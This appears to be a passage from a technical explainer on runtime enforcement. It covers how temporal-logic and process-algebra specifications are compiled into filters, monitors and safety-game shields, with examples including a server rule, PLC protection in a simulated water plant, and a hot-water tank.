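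The difference matters for a filter, which has already released the bad output if it detects a violation one step late. A monitor is still useful with that delay. Past-time formulas can cause the same delay. For example, "At every step, p was off at the previous step" becomes false only after p has been on. In both cases, the usual remedy for safety automata is to stop counting a state as safe once a violation is inevitable. For rewritten formulas, this means checking each one for satisfiability, which can take a lot of computation but has to be done only once.

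### Through nondeterministic automata

The third method starts from a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces. It is usually nondeterministic, so a state may have several transitions for the same letter (one combination of signal values). It accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often. A standard translation turns any LTL formula into such an automaton. In the worst case, the number of states is exponential in the formula's length.

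It is instructive to do this for the negation of the request rule, which says that some request is followed by the action with no approval in between. The automaton guesses which request this will be. It needs three states:

- In *wait*, it can stay in *wait* on any letter. If q is on and r is off, it can also guess that this is the request in question. It then moves to *watch* if p is off and to *violated* if p is on.
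- In *watch*, it stays while p and r are both off, and moves to *violated* if p is on and r is off. If r is on, the guess was wrong and the run ends.
- In *violated*, the only accepting state, it stays for ever.

The original automaton is nondeterministic, so a filter has to follow all its possible runs at once. The subset construction builds a deterministic automaton that does this, whose states are sets of the original's states. It starts in {*wait*}. An unapproved request with p off takes it to {*wait*, *watch*}, and an approval returns it to {*wait*}. If the action occurs when it shouldn't, the new set contains *violated*.

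Kupferman and Vardi prove that this finds exactly the bad prefixes, provided one marks the right sets. When the automaton represents the negated formula, a finite trace is a bad prefix exactly when its set is universal, meaning that every possible continuation is accepted from at least one state in the set. Here the universal sets are the two that contain *violated*, {*wait*, *violated*} and {*wait*, *watch*, *violated*}. A minimisation algorithm merges them, which gives the same three-state safety automaton as before.

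The marking depends on all possible continuations, so hidden contradictions such as F false don't delay it. The construction also avoids having to make a Büchi automaton deterministic for infinite traces, which is notoriously difficult. A filter only needs to classify finite prefixes, and the subset construction is enough for that.

### Monitors with three verdicts

A finite trace can also show that a formula is true. Bauer and colleagues' monitor reports "false" if every infinite continuation of the trace violates the formula, "true" if every continuation satisfies it, and "?" otherwise. They build the monitor for a formula φ as follows.

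1. Translate both φ and ¬φ into Büchi automata.
2. In each automaton, determine which states accept at least one infinite trace. This takes linear time. Treat these states as the accepting states of an ordinary automaton on finite traces.
3. Apply the subset construction to both.
4. Run the two deterministic automata in parallel. If the set for φ contains no accepting state, the verdict is "false". If the set for ¬φ contains none, it is "true". Otherwise it is "?".
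5. Merge equivalent states, which gives the smallest deterministic machine that produces these verdicts.

Their example comes from C++, where a program initialises its static objects in an undefined order before its main function starts. A thread that starts too early may use a lock that doesn't exist yet. The formula ¬spawn U init requires that no thread starts before initialisation is complete. Its monitor has three states, one for each verdict. It stays at "?" until either event occurs, then settles on "true" if initialisation finished first and on "false" if a thread started first.

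A filter acts on the "false" verdict. Bauer and colleagues' monitor is a Moore machine, with a verdict attached to each state, but a designer can turn it into a Mealy filter the same way as the crossing's automaton, with "false" as the error state. After a "true" verdict, the filter can switch itself off. The monitor for the request rule never reaches "true", because a later request can always lead to a violation.

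The formula given to such a monitor need not be a safety property, but if it isn't, the filter enforces only its safety part. For example, ¬spawn U init also contains a liveness requirement, that initialisation eventually finishes, so a filter built from the monitor enforces only ¬spawn W init. For GFp, which requires p to be true infinitely often, the monitor has a single state with the verdict "?", so a filter would never intervene.

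Bauer and colleagues tried 97 LTL formulas from a survey of real specifications, and 43 produced a monitor that only ever outputs "?" (a later passage in their paper gives 44). For the other 54, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. The construction is still standard. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, uses the same product of two automata and the same three verdicts for an observer with limited information. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) adapts the construction to concurrent systems.

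### How large the machine can get

In the worst case, the sizes are much less comfortable.

| Starting point | Size of the deterministic machine |
|---|---|
| Past-time formula with k temporal operators | k bits, so at most 2ᵏ states |
| Büchi automaton with n states | up to exponential in n |
| LTL formula of length n | up to doubly exponential in n |

The double exponential arises because the translation to a Büchi automaton can cause one exponential blow-up and the subset construction can cause another. Kupferman and Vardi show that no method avoids this in general. For an automaton that recognises all the bad prefixes of a safety formula, they give an upper bound of 2^(2^O(n)) states and a lower bound of 2^(2^Ω(√n)). The lower bound holds even for nondeterministic automata, though Bauer and colleagues quote it without the square root.

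The proof uses a property of traces that contain n-bit words and possibly a marker. The first marker must be followed immediately by an n-bit word that has not appeared before. An automaton for the bad prefixes has to track which words have appeared, because if all 2ⁿ of them have, the marker itself already makes a violation inevitable. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of words. For n = 5, that is 32 words and about 4.3 billion sets. The LTL formula has a length of only about n², which explains the square root.

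For verification, Kupferman and Vardi propose avoiding this by using an automaton that recognises at least one bad prefix of every violating trace, rather than all of them. This is enough for a model checker, which only has to determine whether a violation exists. For intentionally and accidentally safe formulas, such an automaton is no harder to build than the ordinary Büchi automaton. It is less useful for a filter, which has to recognise the first bad prefix of every violating trace. A filter can use it for intentionally safe formulas, where it recognises all the bad prefixes, but has to track a set of states because the automaton is still nondeterministic.

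Past-time formulas need at most exponentially many states, but they can't express every property as briefly. The property with the marker also has a past-time version. If that version were short, the method of Havelund and Roşu would produce a machine with fewer states than the lower bound requires, so the past-time version must be exponentially longer than the original formula. Other properties are much shorter in past-time form. It therefore makes sense to use whichever form is shorter, which is often the past-time form for rules about what must have happened before an action.

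The deterministic machine doesn't have to be built in advance. Bauer and colleagues implemented a monitor that stores the current set of automaton states, using one bit per state, and updates it at each step. This monitor never constructs sets that don't occur, but each step takes more work. In their tests, the fully built monitors were always smaller than the two Büchi automata together, so building the machine in advance would have saved memory for those formulas.

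### Storing bits instead of states

A large number of states is not always a problem. For example, a rule might require output y to equal the input x from n steps ago, with the first n outputs equal to 0. The machine has to remember the last n inputs, since each will determine an output within the next n steps. Two histories that differ in any of these inputs need different states, so even the smallest machine has 2ⁿ safe states. For n = 20, that is 1,048,576 states, and a table with an entry for each state and each of the four combinations of x and y would have about 4.2 million entries.

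A circuit needs only 20 one-bit registers in a row. At each step, the filter emits the bit in the last register, shifts the others along one place and stores x in the first. The past-time construction gives the same design, because the rule applies "previously" 20 times and each use needs one bit. Increasing n to 40 would produce over a trillion states but only 40 registers.

A symbolic encoding generalises this by representing a state as a string of bits, and the transition and output functions as Boolean formulas over those bits and the inputs, rather than listing each state. The equations for c, p′ and b are a small example. Inputs can also be handled symbolically. A system with 20 signals has over a million possible letters, and a naive compiler would rewrite the formula once for each. *Symbolic Automata* (2023) instead keeps the derivative as a single expression with conditions on the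 input. For the request rule, those conditions involve only q, r and p, however many other signals the system has.

But a symbolic encoding can't reduce how much information the machine has to store. For the property with the marker, the machine needs one bit for each of the 2ⁿ possible words. That is about a million bits for n = 20, which is manageable, and about 137 gigabytes for n = 40. Kupferman and Vardi note that a doubly exponential automaton still needs exponentially many Boolean variables.

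As with the deadline counters, an encoded machine is much easier to run than to analyse. To find the states from which a violation is inevitable, the compiler has to reason about all the states together. It often represents sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed graphs of Boolean functions. A diagram can be tiny even for a set of millions of states if the set has a regular structure, but it can also grow until it exhausts the computer's memory. Kupferman and Vardi think the deterministic automata may have diagrams of manageable size in practice, but they don't claim this as a result.

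## How is a process-algebraic specification compiled into a filter?

LTL formulas describe signals that all change at the same steps, but servers, protocols and other communicating programs have no common clock. Their designers often use process algebra, a family of notations for describing a system in terms of single actions, such as receiving a request or sending an answer. Formulas in the associated logics can also be compiled into filters, one clause at a time. These filters typically drop a bad action instead of replacing it.

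### Systems as transitions between states

A labelled transition system consists of states, actions and transitions. A transition from s to s′ labelled a means that the system can perform action a in state s and move to s′. A state may have several transitions with the same label, so the current state and the action may not determine the next state. The action τ stands for an internal step that an outside observer cannot see.

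Robin Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS) gives a compact notation for such systems:

- nil does nothing.
- a.P performs a and continues as P.
- P + Q behaves either as P or as Q.
- rec x.P behaves as P, and starts again from the beginning wherever it reaches x.

Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, use a small server as their running example. It receives requests (req), sends answers (ans) and stops when it receives a close message (cls). They compare a good version with a faulty one:

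good = rec x.(req.ans.x + cls.nil)

faulty = rec x.(req.ans.x + req.x + cls.nil)

The faulty server has two transitions for req. One leads to an answer, and the other forgets the request and returns to the start.

### Hennessy-Milner logic with recursion

Hennessy-Milner logic describes what a system can do from a given state. With recursion added, it has these formulas:

| Formula | A state satisfies it when |
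|---|---|
| tt, ff | always, never |
| φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ | it satisfies both, at least one |
| [a]φ | every state it can reach by performing a satisfies φ |
| ⟨a⟩φ | some state it can reach by performing a satisfies φ |
| max X.φ | it belongs to the largest set S that equals the set of states satisfying φ when X stands for S |
| min X.φ | it belongs to the smallest such set |

The formula [a]ff means that the system cannot perform a, because no state satisfies ff. The max operator, or greatest fixed point, expresses rules that apply repeatedly without end.

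The full logic can express everything LTL can. For enforcement, Aceto and colleagues use its safety fragment, which keeps only tt, ff, conjunction, [a], max and variables. A filter that suppresses actions only when necessary must detect that a violation is about to happen, and earlier research showed that this is the largest fragment for which monitors can do so.

Their rule for the server is

max X.[req]([ans]X ∧ [req]ff).

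After a request, a second request must be impossible, and the rule applies again after the answer. The good server satisfies this rule, but the faulty one does not because it can receive two requests in a row.

The formula is weaker than the English rule "no second request before an answer". Its outer part concerns only systems that begin with a request. A system that begins with an unprompted answer satisfies the formula whatever it does afterwards, because no clause covers the state it has reached. To close this gap, one adds a clause that restarts the rule after such an answer:

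max X.([ans]X ∧ [req]([ans]X ∧ [req]ff)).

Neither server in the example sends unprompted answers, so the shorter formula is enough for them.

### The translation, clause by clause

The compiler produces a transducer, a machine that reads each action of the system and decides what the outside world observes. In the notation below, a prefix a means that the machine lets the action a through, and (a→τ) means that it suppresses a. The machine id lets everything through for ever. The synthesis function of Aceto and colleagues has four rules:

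1. tt and ff become id.
2. A variable X becomes a machine variable x.
3. max X.φ becomes rec x.M, where M is the machine for φ.
4. A conjunction [a₁]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ [aₙ]φₙ becomes rec y.(M₁ + … + Mₙ), where y is a new variable. If φᵢ is ff, then Mᵢ is (aᵢ→τ).y, so the machine suppresses the action and stays where it is. Otherwise, Mᵢ lets aᵢ through and continues as the machine for φᵢ.

ff can be translated to id because this rule applies only when the whole formula is ff, which no filter could make a system satisfy. Everywhere else, ff comes directly after an action, and the fourth rule handles it.

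If the system performs an action for which the machine has no transition, the wiring between them lets the action through by default, and the machine becomes id.

For the server, the inner conjunction [ans]X ∧ [req]ff becomes rec y.(ans.x + (req→τ).y). The outer part puts req in front of it and closes the loop. After removal of a redundant recursion, the result is

rec x.req.rec y.(ans.x + (req→τ).y).

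This machine has two states of its own, Idle and Wait, and the default adds a third, Off.

| State | Reads req | Reads ans | Reads cls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | emits req, goes to Wait | emits ans, goes to Off | emits cls, goes to Off |
| Wait | emits nothing, stays in Wait | emits ans, goes to Idle | emits cls, goes to Off |
| Off | emits req | emits ans | emits cls |

The entry for ans in Idle results from the same gap in the formula. With the longer formula, the machine stays in Idle on ans and remains active.

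In the following run, the faulty server forgets its first request.

| Step | Server's action | State before | Emitted | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | req, which it forgets | Idle | req | Wait |
| 2 | req, which it will answer | Wait | nothing | Wait |
| 3 | ans | Wait | ans | Idle |
| 4 | cls | Idle | cls | Off |

The outside world observes one request, one answer and a close message, which obeys the rule.

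### Making the branches disjoint

The fourth rule works only if at most one branch applies to each action. The server rule has an equivalent version that breaks this condition:

max X.([req][ans]X ∧ [req][req]ff).

A direct translation gives rec x.(req.ans.x + req.rec y.(req→τ).y). This machine can take either branch on the first request. If it takes the left branch and a second request follows, it has no transition for that request, so it lets the request through and stops filtering.

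Aceto and colleagues therefore rewrite every formula into a normal form before compiling it. Their algorithm unfolds the recursion, gives each subformula its own equation, and merges equations by the subset construction. The version above yields four equations:

A = [req]B ∧ [req]C, B = [ans]A, C = [req]D, D = ff.

After a request, both B and C must hold, so the algorithm combines them into one state:

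{A} = [req]{B, C}, {B, C} = [ans]{A} ∧ [req]{D}, {D} = ff.

Reading these equations back as a formula gives the original server rule, with disjoint branches.

Actions that carry data need one more step, because their conditions may overlap only partly. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, give a rule that applies after an input on port a. Sending the value 4 on any port is a violation, and sending any value except 3 on port a restarts the rule. Sending 4 on port a matches both clauses. Splitting the conditions produces three separate cases:

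- A value other than 3 or 4 on port a restarts the rule.
- The value 4 on port a is a violation.
- The value 4 on any other port is a violation.

The normalised formula printed in the paper leaves out the last case, so a filter compiled from it would let a 4 through on another port. Such errors are a good reason to have a program do the splitting. Splitting can make the filter large, because k overlapping conditions can produce up to 2ᵏ − 1 cases, and the subset construction may add another exponential increase.

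### What the filter guarantees

Aceto and colleagues prove two properties of the machine M that their function produces from a normalised formula φ:

- Soundness: if any system at all satisfies φ, then every system satisfies φ once M filters it.
- Transparency: if a system already satisfies φ, then the filtered system is strongly bisimilar to it. Each of the two can match every step of the other, and the states they reach are bisimilar again.

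Strong bisimilarity requires more than identical traces, because two systems with the same traces can still differ in what they can do next after a given trace. A transparent filter must preserve these possible next actions too.

The 2018 paper extends the result to the whole safety fragment by proving that every formula in it has a normal form. The abstract of the 2022 paper also calls the whole fragment enforceable, but the paper's theorem covers only normalised formulas. According to the 2022 paper, the 2018 algorithm handles formulas in which each condition uses data from the current action alone. A formula that refers to earlier data is still covered if its branches are already disjoint.

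The fragment excludes disjunction because a filter observes only what a system does, not what it could have done instead. For example, [req]ff ∨ [ans]ff requires that a system be unable to receive a request or unable to send an answer. A system that offers a choice between the two actions violates this formula, while one that can only receive a request satisfies it. When the filter reads a request, it cannot distinguish between these two systems. Suppressing the request may alter a correct system, and letting it through may leave an incorrect one unchanged. An LTL filter does not face this problem, because LTL formulas concern only the trace that actually occurs.

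Transparency as defined above protects only systems that satisfy the whole formula. A filter could suppress one surplus answer from a faulty server, block everything afterwards, and still count as transparent. In 2022, Aceto and colleagues ruled this out with eventual transparency, which requires the filter to leave the system's behaviour unchanged once the system reaches a state from which it satisfies what remains of the formula. This is close to the transparency that Pinisetty and colleagues require of synchronous enforcers, which also applies after a correction.

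### When the result is a Mealy machine

The server's filter is a Mealy machine if "nothing" counts as an output symbol. It has three states, reads one action at a time and emits one symbol in response. On the same condition, the filter for any normalised formula with finitely many actions and no stored data is also a Mealy machine. "Nothing" makes sense as an output on a message channel, where it means silence, but not at a road crossing.

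Stored data can make the machine infinite. Aceto and colleagues generalise the server rule to every port except one, which they call j. When a request arrives on port d, the machine stores d and then suppresses further requests on d until an answer goes out on d. With n such ports, an ordinary Mealy machine needs one waiting state for each, so n + 2 states in all. With infinitely many ports, no finite machine will do. (The generalised formula also has no clause for a request on port e while port d is waiting, so such a request switches the filter off.)

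The 2022 paper has a rule that needs more states. It requires the server to follow each answer with a log entry containing both the request and the answer, so the filter has to store both values to recognise the correct entry. If each is a 32-bit number, there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion states. A program can store the two values in two variables, but a compiler cannot list all the states.

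Insertions are a separate obstacle, because a Mealy machine emits a symbol only when it reads one. The transducers of Aceto and colleagues can emit actions that the system never performed, and one of their examples emits a request and an answer before the system has done anything. A Mealy machine cannot imitate this spontaneous output, but it can imitate a transducer that adds a fixed number of actions to each action it reads, by treating the whole string as one output symbol.

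### Why inputs need different treatment

The 2018 construction treats req like any other action, even though req is an input. In step 2 of the run, the server received a request that was never observed outside the system. No client can have taken part in that step, so it is unclear who sent the request.

Aceto and colleagues resolve this by separating what the filter does to an action from the effect outside.

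| Effect outside | For an output of the system | For an input to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the action | suppress it | hide the port, and feed the system a default value if it is stuck |
| Enable the action | insert it | accept the message and keep it from the system |
| Adapt the action | change the value or the port | change the value or the port on the way in |

The new synthesis function changes the translation of [a]ff. If a is an output, the filter suppresses it as before. If a is an input, the function blocks it by giving the filter no transition that accepts it, since unspecified inputs, unlike outputs, are blocked by default. The function also adds an insertion that supplies a default value on the blocked port, so that a system waiting for that input does not wait forever. To do this, it needs a finite list of the system's input ports. It also adds a catch-all branch for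 inputs that the formula doesn't mention, since the filter would otherwise block those too.

The logic does not allow conditions on the value of an input, because the environment chooses that value. For example, a formula can temporarily forbid all requests on a port, but it cannot forbid only requests whose value is 7.

The default value keeps the system running, but not always usefully. One server in the paper consumes a start-up message before it handles its first request. When a client sends a request, the server treats it as the start-up message and waits for another message. The filter hides the port from the client and supplies the default value, which the server answers. The client observes one request followed by one answer, as the rule requires, but the server has answered the default value and not the client's request.

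These insertions also stop the filter from being a strict Mealy machine, because no visible action triggers them. If the system signals that it is ready to read from a port, the designer can make the filter a Mealy machine again by treating that signal as an input symbol.

### Enforcement for industrial controllers

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) operate pumps, valves and centrifuges by repeating a scan cycle in which they read their sensors, compute, and send commands. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) uses process algebra to protect PLCs against malware. It describes controllers in a timed calculus with two special actions, *tick* for the passing of a time slot and *end* for the end of a scan cycle. The filter runs on separate hardware with no internet or USB access, so an attacker who takes over the controller cannot reach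 the filter.

Their specifications are regular expressions over actions. A rule for a fixed number of cycles combines choices, sequences and intersections, and a star repeats it for ever. The main clause of the synthesis covers a choice between permitted actions:

- If the controller performs a permitted action, the filter lets it through and continues with the rest of the rule.
- If the controller performs any other command, the filter suppresses it and stays where it is.
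- If the controller ends its cycle too early, the filter inserts a permitted action, and repeats this until the rule allows the cycle to end.

Suppose a rule requires the command *close* in the current cycle, and a corrupted controller sends *open* and then ends the cycle. The filter suppresses *open*, inserts *close* and lets the cycle end. The insertions are harmless here because they fit within one cycle. If a whole scan cycle counts as one step, the filter acts as a Mealy filter, reading the sensors and the proposed commands and emitting corrected commands. When a rule permits several insertions, the implementation picks one by a fixed priority order.

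For a rule of size m with k intersections and a set P of possible actions, synthesis takes time proportional to |P| · mᵏ⁺¹, since each intersection takes the product of two machines. Lanotte and colleagues prove that the filter is sound, transparent and does not cause a deadlock. The deadlock result requires the rule to allow for the controller's waiting time at the start of each cycle. If the rule has no *tick*, a controller that waits for one slot gets stuck, because the filter may neither permit nor suppress the passing of time. They also assume that a normal cycle takes less than half the maximum time, so that the filter has time to insert a complete set of commands.

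They tested the method on a simulated, simplified water treatment plant with three tanks, each controlled by its own PLC. The controllers ran on Raspberry Pi computers and the filters on reprogrammable chips (FPGAs). They attacked the plant with five pieces of malware designed to overflow a tank or damage the valve or a pump.

In the first attack, the controller of tank 1 dropped every command to close the valve that feeds tank 2. The filters enforced one rule per controller. The rule for tank 1 required its pumps to stay off for a while after the tank was full, and the rule for tank 2 required its controller to keep requesting closure of the valve when that tank was full. Tank 2 overflowed even though all the rules held, because none of them required tank 1's controller to act on requests from tank 2's controller. When Lanotte and colleagues added that requirement, the filter closed the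 valve itself and the tank no longer overflowed.

In the second attack, the malware subtracted 30 from the level that tank 2's controller read, so the controller never sent a request to close the valve. The new rule for tank 1 could not work without that request, so the filter on tank 2 had to insert it.

Two other attacks opened and closed the valve rapidly to wear it out, one through direct commands and the other through false requests. One rule on the first controller stopped both attacks by forbidding opening and closing commands in the same block of 10,000 cycles (ten seconds). The star repeats this rule over consecutive blocks, so the valve can still open at the end of one block and close at the start of the next. But it can change direction at most once per block, which is enough to prevent the damage.

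### Filters from a witness system

In *Through Modeling to Synthesis of Security Automata* (2006) and related work, Martinelli and Matteucci instead consider a known component S that runs alongside an unknown one. They look for a controller that makes the whole system satisfy φ whatever the unknown component does.

Their first tool is partial model checking, which moves the known component into the formula. It computes a formula φ/S such that S and P together satisfy φ exactly when P alone satisfies φ/S. If the components only take turns and do not synchronise, the rule for [a]ψ is

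([a]ψ)/S = [a](ψ/S) ∧ (ψ/S′ for every S′ that S can reach by performing a).

The first part covers the case where P performs a, and the second covers the case where S does. For example, let φ = [send][send]ff, which permits at most one message, and let S = send.nil. The rule then gives φ/S = [send]ff. The unknown component must not send anything, because S could send the only permitted message at any time.

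The second tool is a controller operator, which defines how a controller and the unknown component run together. In the simplest version, an action occurs only if both can perform it, so the controlled component can do only what the controller can do. Formulas of the safety fragment remain true when a system loses behaviour, so if the controller satisfies φ/S, the controlled component does too. A satisfiability procedure for the logic can find such a controller. Other operators also let the controller suppress and insert actions.

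Aceto and colleagues point out that this synthesis takes a "witness" system as a parameter in addition to the formula, and that the filter makes the controlled system mimic the witness. The process nil satisfies every satisfiable formula of the safety fragment, but with the simplest operator, using it as the witness would block every action. A useful witness therefore has to allow as much as the formula permits. The translation from normalised formulas avoids this problem because it blocks or suppresses an action only where the formula has ff.

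### From a logic of Mealy machines

In *Coalgebraic Logic and Synthesis of Mealy Machines* (2008), Bonsangue, Rutten and Silva designed a logic specifically for Mealy machines, whereas the constructions so far start from a logic about systems in general. They derived it from coalgebra, a general theory of state-based systems that describes a state by its outputs and successors. In this logic, a↓b means that the machine outputs b on input a, and a(φ) means that φ holds after input a. The logic also has tt (true), conjunction and a greatest fixed point, written νx.φ.

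Each formula serves as a state of the machine. On an input a, the compiler reads off the output and the next formula as follows:

| Formula | Output on a | Next formula |
|---|---|---|
| tt, or a clause about another input | any | tt |
| a↓b | b | tt |
| a(φ) | any | φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the output that satisfies both | the conjunction of both next formulas |
| νx.φ | as for φ with νx.φ in place of x | likewise |

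Compilation terminates if the compiler ignores the order and repetition of conjuncts, because only finitely many formulas can then occur. Conversely, every finite Mealy machine can be described by a formula.

The longer server rule gives a filter with the states Idle and Wait. Leaving out cls, its formula is

νx.(req↓req ∧ ans↓ans ∧ ans(x) ∧ req(νy.(req↓none ∧ ans↓ans ∧ req(y) ∧ ans(x)))).

When a request arrives, the whole formula outputs req and becomes its inner formula, Wait. In Wait, another request produces no output and leaves the formula unchanged, and an answer leads back to Idle.

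This formula is longer than the server rule because it prescribes the filter's response to every action, whereas the rule only states what must not happen. In *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, Cassar (2018) similarly objects that designers of edit automata have to work out themselves where the machine should suppress or insert an action. A logic of Mealy machines is more convenient if the designer has chosen the corrections, or wants to leave some outputs open and combine several partial descriptions.

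Partial descriptions can contradict each other. If one requires req↓req and another req↓none, no output satisfies both, and the machine is stuck when a request arrives. The contradiction may not appear until several steps into a run. Choosing a different output earlier would not avoid it, because the next formula depends only on the current formula and the input.

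## How does a filter act before a violation has become unavoidable?

If a filter checks only whether the proposed output breaks a rule at the current step, it may pass an output that lets the environment force a violation later. The road crossing and the request rule avoid this problem because each has an output that is legal in every state: red lights for the crossing and a blocked action for the request rule. When no single output is legal in every state, the filter has to know from which states it can still stay safe. A designer can compute these states in advance by treating the specification as a game against the environment.

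### Safe states that are already lost

Bloem and colleagues give an example with one input signal i and one output signal o. The safety automaton starts in state r₀ and stays there as long as o equals i. If they differ, it moves to r₁, which is also safe. From r₁, the next input alone determines whether the automaton enters the unsafe state.

Suppose the controller proposes an o that differs from i. A filter that checks only the next state allows this output because r₁ is safe. If the environment then supplies the harmful input, both values of o lead to the unsafe state. The filter should have set o equal to i one step earlier, in r₀.

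The usual clean-up of a safety automaton removes only states from which a violation is inevitable, so it keeps r₁. A trace that reaches r₁ isn't a bad prefix, because it can still satisfy the property if the inputs are favourable. But a filter can't choose the inputs, so it has to avoid r₁. Removing r₁ may leave other states without a safe output for some input, so the designer has to repeat the check until it finds no more such states.

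### The safety game

A safety game is a tuple (G, g₀, I, O, δ, F), where G is a finite set of game states, g₀ is the initial state, I and O are the sets of inputs and outputs, δ gives the next state, and F is the set of safe states. In each round, the environment picks an input x, then the system picks an output y, and the game moves from its current state g to δ(g, x, y). The system wins if the game only ever visits safe states.

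A strategy for the system is a function that maps each state and input to an output. It is a winning strategy from a state g if the system wins when it starts in g and follows the strategy, whatever the environment does. The winning region W is the set of states from which the system has a winning strategy. The specification is realizable if W contains the initial state.

The system picks o after seeing i, as a Mealy machine does. In the example, W contains only r₀, because the system can always copy i to o. If the system had to pick o first, as a Moore machine does, r₀ would not be in W either, and the specification would be unrealizable.

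### Computing the winning region

The algorithm starts with all the safe states and removes those that the system can't defend:

1. Set W₀ = F.
2. Let Wₖ₊₁ contain each state g in Wₖ such that, for every input x, some output y gives δ(g, x, y) ∈ Wₖ.
3. If Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ, stop. Otherwise, repeat step 2.

The algorithm terminates because F is finite and every round except the last removes at least one state. From any state in the final set, the system can answer every input in a way that keeps the game inside the set. It can therefore stay there forever, so every state in the final set is winning.

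The final set is also the largest set with this property. Let S be any set of safe states in which the system can always answer and stay in S. Then S is contained in W₀. If S is contained in Wₖ, each answer that leads back to S also leads back to Wₖ, so the next round removes no state of S. By induction, S is contained in the final set. The winning region W is such a set, since each move of a winning strategy must lead to another winning state. The final set therefore equals W.

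Removing one state can force the removal of others. This happens at the crossing if the specification bans keeping both lights red for two steps in a row. The safe states are H (highway green), F (farm road green) and B (both red). The first round removes B, because an emergency in B requires both lights to stay red, which the ban forbids. The second round removes H and F, because an emergency in either state leads only to B. W is then empty, so the specification is unrealizable.

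In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirements, if possible, when no safe action exists. The designer can also add an assumption about the environment, for example that emergencies at the crossing never last more than one step. B then splits into two states. If the lights went red because of an emergency, there can't be another emergency in the next step, so one road can get a green light. If they went red without an emergency, one may begin in the next step, and the system loses. The winning region consists of H, F and the first version of B. The specification is now realizable, but the filter must never let both lights go red without an emergency. Since a green light can pass from one road to the other only through B, cars on the farm road may have to wait for an emergency before they get a green light. Solving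 the game shows, before anyone installs the filter, that the ban on staying red was a bad rule.

The game also determines how early a filter has to issue grants when several clients have deadlines and only one can receive a grant at a time. With two clients, the first round removes the state in which both must receive a grant immediately. If both have two steps left, the filter must therefore ensure that one receives a grant now, even if the controller proposes none. With more clients, a state is winning exactly when, for every t, at most t clients need a grant within the next t steps (provided new requests have a deadline of at least as many steps as there are clients). With three clients, the filter may have to issue a grant two steps early.

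Checking every remaining state in every round can take quadratic time. A faster version works backwards from the unsafe states. For each state and input, it counts the outputs that still lead to a remaining state. When it removes a state, it lowers the count for each move that led there. If a count reaches zero, the system has no safe output for that input, so the algorithm also removes the state with that count. It processes each edge of the game graph only once, which gives the linear running time that Bloem and colleagues cite for safety games, though the graph can be very large.

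### Turning the region into a filter

Once the designer has the winning region, the filter follows directly. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it as follows. In game state g, with input x and proposed output y, the filter emits

λ(g, (x, y)) = y, if δ(g, x, y) ∈ W

λ(g, (x, y)) = y′, otherwise, where y′ is a fixed output with δ(g, x, y′) ∈ W.

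The filter then moves to the state that the game reaches with the emitted output, rather than with the proposed one. The filter is a Mealy machine whose states are the winning states of the game, and the designer can delete any that it can't reach from g₀. A suitable y′ always exists, because otherwise the algorithm would have removed g. If there are several, any of them is allowed.

The machine starts in W and never leaves it, so the emitted trace is safe whatever the controller proposes. Because W is the largest possible region, the filter replaces an output only if passing it would allow the environment to force a violation.

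### Environment models and a water tank

Many safety rules concern quantities that the filter can't set directly, such as the position of a car or the level of water in a tank. If the car's position were an unrestricted input, the environment could put the car over a cliff at any step, and the filter would lose the game from the start. The designer therefore needs an environment model, which describes how the world may respond to actions. The model can be coarse, but it must allow everything the real environment can do.

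Alshiekh and colleagues represent both the specification and the environment model as safety automata and build the game from their product. Each game state records the current state of both automata. It is safe if the specification still holds, or if the environment has already violated the model, in which case the filter no longer guarantees anything.

Their example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. When it is closed, nothing flows in. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second in either case. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the specification is

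G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

A filter that looks only one second ahead would allow the controller to open the valve at 94 litres. If nobody uses water, the level could reach 96 litres after one second and 98 after two. In the third second, the tank could overflow, but closing the valve would break the three-second rule.

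The correct thresholds follow from the worst case. In whole litres, the level must stay between 1 and 99. If the valve opens at level L, up to 2 litres may flow in during each of the next three seconds while nothing flows out. L + 3 × 2 must therefore be at most 99, so L can be at most 93. If the valve closes at level L, up to 1 litre may flow out during each of the next three seconds. L − 3 × 1 must therefore be at least 1, so L must be at least 4. The shield in the paper has the same thresholds.

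The algorithm finds these limits without being given the formulas. The valve has six relevant states, because it can be open or closed and may have to keep its setting for two more seconds, one more second or none. The flows respond to the valve setting, so the environment moves second in this version of the game. A state survives a round if some permitted setting leads to a surviving state whatever the flows are.

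In the first round, the algorithm removes levels 98 and 99 where the valve must stay open, and level 1 where it must stay closed. In the second round, it removes levels 96 and 97 where the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and level 2 where it must stay closed for two more seconds. The third round removes nothing.

| Valve state | Winning levels (litres) | Settings the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
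| Open, two more seconds required | 1 to 95 | open |
| Open, one more second required | 1 to 97 | open |
| Open, free to change | 1 to 99 | open up to 97, closed from 4 |
| Closed, two more seconds required | 3 to 99 | closed |
| Closed, one more second required | 2 to 99 | closed |
| Closed, free to change | 1 to 99 | closed from 2, open up to 93 |

Only nine combinations of valve state and level are lost. Whenever the valve is free to change, at least one setting is safe at every level from 1 to 99. At most levels both settings are safe, so the controller can choose between them to pursue other goals, such as saving energy, as the paper's learning system tries to do.

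The product game that Alshiekh and colleagues build has 602 states. One is an error state that represents every violation of the specification, and another, which they call the paradise state, represents every contradiction of the environment model. The other 600 are about the number one would expect from combining six valve states with levels in whole litres.

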